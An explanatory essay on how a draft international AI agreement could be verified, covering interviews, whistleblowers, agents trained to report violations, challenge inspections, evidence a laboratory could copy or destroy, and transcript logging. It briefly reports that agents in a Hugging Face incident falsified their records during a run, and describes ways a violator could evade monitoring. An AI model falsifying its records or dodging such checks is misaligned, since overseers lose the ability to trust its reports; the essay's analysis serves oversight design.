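The method depends on large groups finding it hard to keep a secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, Meta listed 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each person who knew about a violation had an independent 2 percent chance of revealing it in a given year (an invented figure), somebody would almost certainly reveal it that year if 287 people knew, but the chance would be only about 18 percent if ten did.

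*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists keeping an organisation small as one way to evade whistleblower programmes. This used to limit how much research the organisation could do, but a small team with capable agents can run hundreds of experiments.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues recognise that automation could leave fewer staff who might talk, but they say some people would probably remain even if agents did all the engineering, including the organisation's leaders, the workers who build and maintain data centres, and the people who oversee AI systems in use. Staff could also expose attempts to defeat the technical checks. One interviewee who had worked in hardware manufacturing told them that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design.

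This works for some questions. Leaders can say what a project was for, and technicians can say which machines ran through the night. But neither group is likely to know what the experiments tested or which ones failed, and like researchers who delegate their work, they cannot tell an interviewer what they never knew. The leaders may also be the people who ordered the violation. Data-centre workers have less reason to hide it, but they might not be able to tell a forbidden experiment from a permitted one.

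The MIRI team based its controls on the AI of 2025. In August of that year, it judged that ordinary use of existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, but warned that models able to automate AI development would require more invasive controls. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing many research tasks without help, so a treaty signed now would probably need rules for what agents may work on, as well as for people and training runs.

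Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more confident about interviews. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they rate interviews as highly feasible within a year and expect both interviews and whistleblowers to be critical if countries need verification soon. They value interviews for being flexible enough to test even a loosely worded safety commitment, whereas many technical methods can check only narrow claims about a model. They want interviews to take place on neutral ground with guarantees of safety.

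Wasil and colleagues would use interviews partly to give potential whistleblowers a chance to speak. A government might block employees' calls and messages to inspectors, but if every employee regularly meets an inspector in person, nobody attracts attention by doing so. The inspectors would also examine documents, training records and possibly code at AI companies. A violator could evade these checks by doing the work in an organisation it had not registered as an AI developer.

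### Agents that report violations

If AI agents replace the staff who might have reported violations, perhaps the agents could report them instead. Mauricio Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train AI agents that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A violator could remove this behaviour or never train it in, but Baker and colleagues point out that people would have to do that at some point, and one of them might report it.

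That gives inspectors more possible witnesses, but perhaps only one or two if a few trusted engineers could retrain the model. The training itself may also be difficult. Scher and Thiergart discuss a similar idea, in which countries agree to train models that will not help anyone break a treaty. They estimate that it could take from one year to perhaps a hundred, depending on how capable the models are. Users can already trick models into ignoring their training, and a government that wanted to cheat could use the same tricks.

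Investigators found no agent that had tried to alert a human about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had not trained its agents as treaty monitors, so this shows only that developers cannot count on agents to report violations without special training.

False alarms would be another problem. Suppose a laboratory's agents carry out 100,000 runs in a month, and ten of these are part of a forbidden project. If agents report eight of those ten, but also report one in every thousand innocent runs, inspectors will receive about 108 reports, of which 100 are wrong. Inspectors could still notice that eight came from the same project. They can also check a false report easily if the transcript survives, by reading what the agent was working on.

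An agent needs a way to deliver its report. Developers often cut agents off from the internet for good security reasons, and the laboratory would run any remaining channel. Software could automatically copy each report to an outside body, but inspectors would have to check that the laboratory had not disabled the software. They could test this by giving an agent a fake forbidden task, though the agent might detect the test.

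### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The draft models its challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997. A member that suspects another of cheating can request an inspection of any site on the other's territory. Under the Convention's Article IX, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it.

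*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the treaty text that sets the timetable. At least 12 hours before inspectors land, the inspected state learns which site they want to see. For most declared sites, it must get them to the perimeter within 24 hours of landing and let them in after a briefing and discussion of at most three hours. Inspectors could therefore be inside about 39 hours after the minimum notice. At an undeclared site, the two sides can argue for days over where the perimeter runs, and the state has up to 108 hours from the landing to provide access, or five days from the minimum notice.

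In the meantime the state must record the vehicles that leave, but it doesn't have to start until 12 hours after the inspectors land. Once inspectors reach the perimeter, they can check departing vehicles, within limits, but they may not search people or private cars. This gap is tolerable if the suspected evidence is a chemical reactor, but a person could carry an AI model out in a pocket.

Once inspectors are inside, the state can protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical tests to checking whether certain listed substances are present. But it must make every reasonable effort to show that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. Inspectors at a chemical plant can do without the computers because they can still wipe a pipe and test the cloth, but nearly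 everything they would want to examine at an AI laboratory is on a computer.

An agreement on AI would therefore need some other way to protect secrets. Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe auditors who can run tests on a company's models, code and data but receive only limited results. In the strictest version, they get only a yes or no on whether the company has complied, much like the chemical test that reveals only whether a listed substance is present. The auditors could be AI agents, whose memory inspectors can wipe afterwards. But a yes or no gives an interviewer very little to ask about, so inspectors would probably need more detail after a company failed a test.

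The Convention also gives inspectors the right to interview anyone who works at the site. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Rules of Verification*, representatives of the inspected state must be present, and they may object to questions they consider irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists that a question is relevant, the team must submit it to the state in writing. The reply may come from an official rather than the person who did the work, and inspectors lose the advantage of an unexpected question.

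### An inspection that nobody has requested

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. No member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have instead asked the OPCW for less formal missions, in Syria and elsewhere.

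Governments have had reasons to request a challenge inspection. In April 2018 the United States and its allies fired missiles at sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) recounts that Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross International asked why the United States had not requested an inspection first if it had such specific intelligence about the sites. A request would have alerted Syria to which sites were under suspicion, and the United States would have had to include the relevant information behind its concern. An inspection that found nothing would also have embarrassed the United States. An accuser would face similar problems under the draft AI agreement.

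The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations, but that is hard to measure. The OPCW stays ready for inspections, and in September 2024 it trained inspectors in investigative interviewing with role-playing exercises. Yet 51 of its 193 members had not told it where inspectors should enter their country, which could delay an inspection by hours that the timetable does not allow. The OPCW also reports that a seven-year limit on inspectors' employment makes it hard to keep skills and experience, so it has begun rehiring former inspectors.

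Interviews have recently been useful in Syria without a challenge inspection. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from the fallen Assad regime gave information about undeclared items at one location. The OPCW postponed a visit because the area was unsafe, and advised the Syrian authorities to leave the items where they were (OPCW, 2026). In January 2026 it received the information it needed to travel safely, and the visit took place. The Security Council heard in March that the organisation had interviewed former experts and collected 19 samples and more than 6,000 documents, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), a transcript of the session. As with Iraq's anthrax scientists, the experts had less to fear after the regime fell. The OPCW could wait several months because the new authorities were cooperating and the evidence was physical.

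### Access within 24 hours, if both powers agree

The draft AI agreement gives the inspected side far less time, but makes inspections easier to block.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop an inspection | Three-quarters of the Executive Council | Any one member of the Executive Council |
| Time until access | Up to five days after the minimum notice | 24 hours after the Council's decision |
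| People leaving the site | Inspectors may not search them | Officials may inspect them |
| Choice of inspectors | No citizens of the accusing or accused state | Both states must approve the team |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 on each party's territory |
| Interviews at the site | Any staff, with state representatives present | Not specified |

The Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and it would have to approve every inspection by consensus. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own laboratories. The MIRI team argues that no agreement is viable without both countries, and its draft lets each continue to gather its own intelligence on the other. Perhaps neither would sign without a veto, but challenge inspections would then work mainly against other countries, which are less likely to be training the most advanced models.

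Mauricio Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors have done. This would discourage vetoes. But a company with valuable model weights has an innocent reason to keep foreign inspectors out, so a refusal would be weaker evidence of a violation than in a chemical or nuclear case.

A laboratory may get more than 24 hours' warning, because the draft also has a procedure for raising concerns before asking for an inspection. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify the matter. An accuser who used this procedure first would give the laboratory almost a week to prepare. If the evidence is on a computer and could be erased, the accuser should go straight to the Council.

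Even the Council's debate could alert the laboratory, since the accused country may have a seat on the Council. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision.

### What a laboratory can move in a day

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. The laboratory could send out 54 copies in the 24 hours before inspectors enter.

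To copy the model once in 24 hours, the laboratory would need a much slower connection, about 185 megabits a second, which many homes have. If inspectors took five days to get in, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, 37 megabits a second would be enough. Officials searching cars at the gate would not detect the transfer, because it would happen over the network.

Transcripts are smaller still. Suppose a project has 1,300 of them, about as many as the Hugging Face investigators collected, and each contains 2 million tokens at four bytes a token. Together they would fill about 10 gigabytes, which the same 10-gigabit connection could copy in roughly eight seconds. A laboratory that had encrypted the files could destroy them even faster by deleting the key.

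A day would also give a dishonest laboratory time to prepare false evidence before the inspectors arrived. Agents could rewrite thousands of transcripts to remove a project's name and adjust the dates to match. They could then check the edited files for the kind of contradictions that gave Iraq's witnesses away, although they might miss a copy that someone else held.

Shortening the deadline would not help much. A laboratory that could delete an encryption key in a minute would have time to do so whether inspectors took 24 hours or six. Inspectors need evidence that is too heavy to move, that the laboratory does not control, or that it has already promised to keep.

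### What would still be there

AI chips are the most obvious example of evidence that is hard to move, because thousands of them fill many racks. Under the draft, officials could also watch the site and inspect vehicles during the 24 hours. Inspectors could count the chips and compare their serial numbers with sales records, as the IAEA did with machine tools in Iraq. Wasil and colleagues suggest that chips could also keep logs of their activity.

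Power records would show when the chips were busy, and inspectors could use them to estimate how much computing took place. An electricity company's meter readings are outside the laboratory's control. If a laboratory said that a large cluster had been idle in March, but the meter showed it drawing nearly full power all month, the laboratory would have to explain the discrepancy. Wasil and colleagues caution that such measurements may reveal only large violations.

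Inspectors could detect the copying from network records. If an internet provider logs traffic volume, it will have a record of 2 terabytes leaving the building soon after the notice arrived. Inspectors could use the log to decide whom to question and where to look for a second copy, though it would not show what the laboratory had sent. A copy also needs chips to run on, so inspectors might find it on another cluster.

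The staff would still be there too, though the laboratory would have had a day to brief them. In that time it could teach a few people a simple story, but it would have more trouble preparing managers, technicians and security guards for questions about particular nights, especially if it did not know which nights the inspectors had picked from the power records. Article X leaves open whether inspectors could question staff during a challenge inspection. A workable version should explicitly give inspectors that right and let them choose on arrival whom to question.

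### Duties to keep records

The draft would give inspectors access to the code, data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from approved training runs. Laboratories would also have to make controlled research, which is restricted but not banned, available for review. But the articles on training, research and inspections do not require laboratories to keep their agents' transcripts.

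An agreement could fill the largest gap that delegated research leaves by requiring laboratories to store every research agent's transcript for several years, using software that the agents cannot alter. Storage would be affordable. If a company has 1,000 researchers and each researcher's agents produce a billion tokens a day, the transcripts would take up 4 terabytes a day at four bytes a token, twice the size of the trillion-parameter model.

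Companies would object to giving rivals or foreign governments a complete record of their research, and a central archive would attract thieves. Companies could instead keep the transcripts and send only a digital fingerprint of each one to an outside body every hour. A company could still delete a transcript, but it could not alter it undetected or deny that it had existed. Failing to produce the transcript would then be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove what it had contained.

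A fingerprint cannot show that a transcript was true when the software recorded it. Some agents in the Hugging Face case falsified their records during the run, so the recording software must be out of the agents' reach. A laboratory could also run a secret project on machines that record nothing. To find it, inspectors could use what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips have done and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

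The margin for unexplained chip-hours has to be small. In a 30-day month, a cluster of 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours. If the register accounts for 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 are less than 3 percent of the total, but at 40 percent of peak speed they would allow nearly 3 × 10²³ operations. That is about 28 times the amount above which a training run needs approval, and enough for thousands of small experiments.

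The Council could also order a laboratory not to delete anything after it received notice. A determined violator would ignore the order, but an honest company would suspend its routine deletion of old files, which inspectors might otherwise mistake for a cover-up.

### Auditors who are already inside

The draft would place American and Chinese auditors in selected high-risk organisations, including projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. Because these auditors would work on site every day, they would not need to give notice before an inspection. The MIRI team points to American nuclear power plants as an example, each of which has two resident government inspectors.

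Unlike later visitors, resident auditors of delegated research could question an agent during a run, before the text it is working from is lost. When a researcher stopped an experiment, they could also ask her why that same day. If she later gave a different reason, inspectors would have the auditor as a second human witness.

AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators voluntarily. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

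In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements differ from the draft's in who chooses the auditors. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited theirs. Evaluators who depend on an invitation may hesitate to offend the company, as METR's investigators admitted after the Hugging Face attack. Auditors from a rival government would have less reason to avoid offence but more reason to steal secrets, and staff might be much less willing to talk to them. Six people cannot read everything a company's agents write, so resident auditors would have to delegate much of the reading to AI or follow only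 a few projects closely.

### When employees talk to outsiders

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said its investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

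The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Employees can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important, and a company that enforces the rule sincerely can still frighten its other staff. OpenAI did not cut ties with METR, and the following month it admitted METR and three other organisations. But access to the building is less useful to an evaluator if employees are unsure which conversations could get them fired.

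Article X of the draft would void any contract that stopped employees from reporting violations, forbid employers to dismiss them for doing so, and require governments to offer asylum to them and their families. These protections cover credible information about violations of the agreement or about other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. Much of what an employee might discuss with an evaluator, such as a doubt about a test or a colleague's odd result, would not meet that standard. Interviewers in Iraq often learned most from such details.

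A narrower rule might suit both employers and staff. Mauricio Baker and colleagues would limit conversations to an agreed scope and let employees confidentially read some of their employer's claims to the inspectors. A technician who knew that a cluster had run all night could then see that the company had declared it idle, and would know she was allowed to tell the inspectors that it had run.
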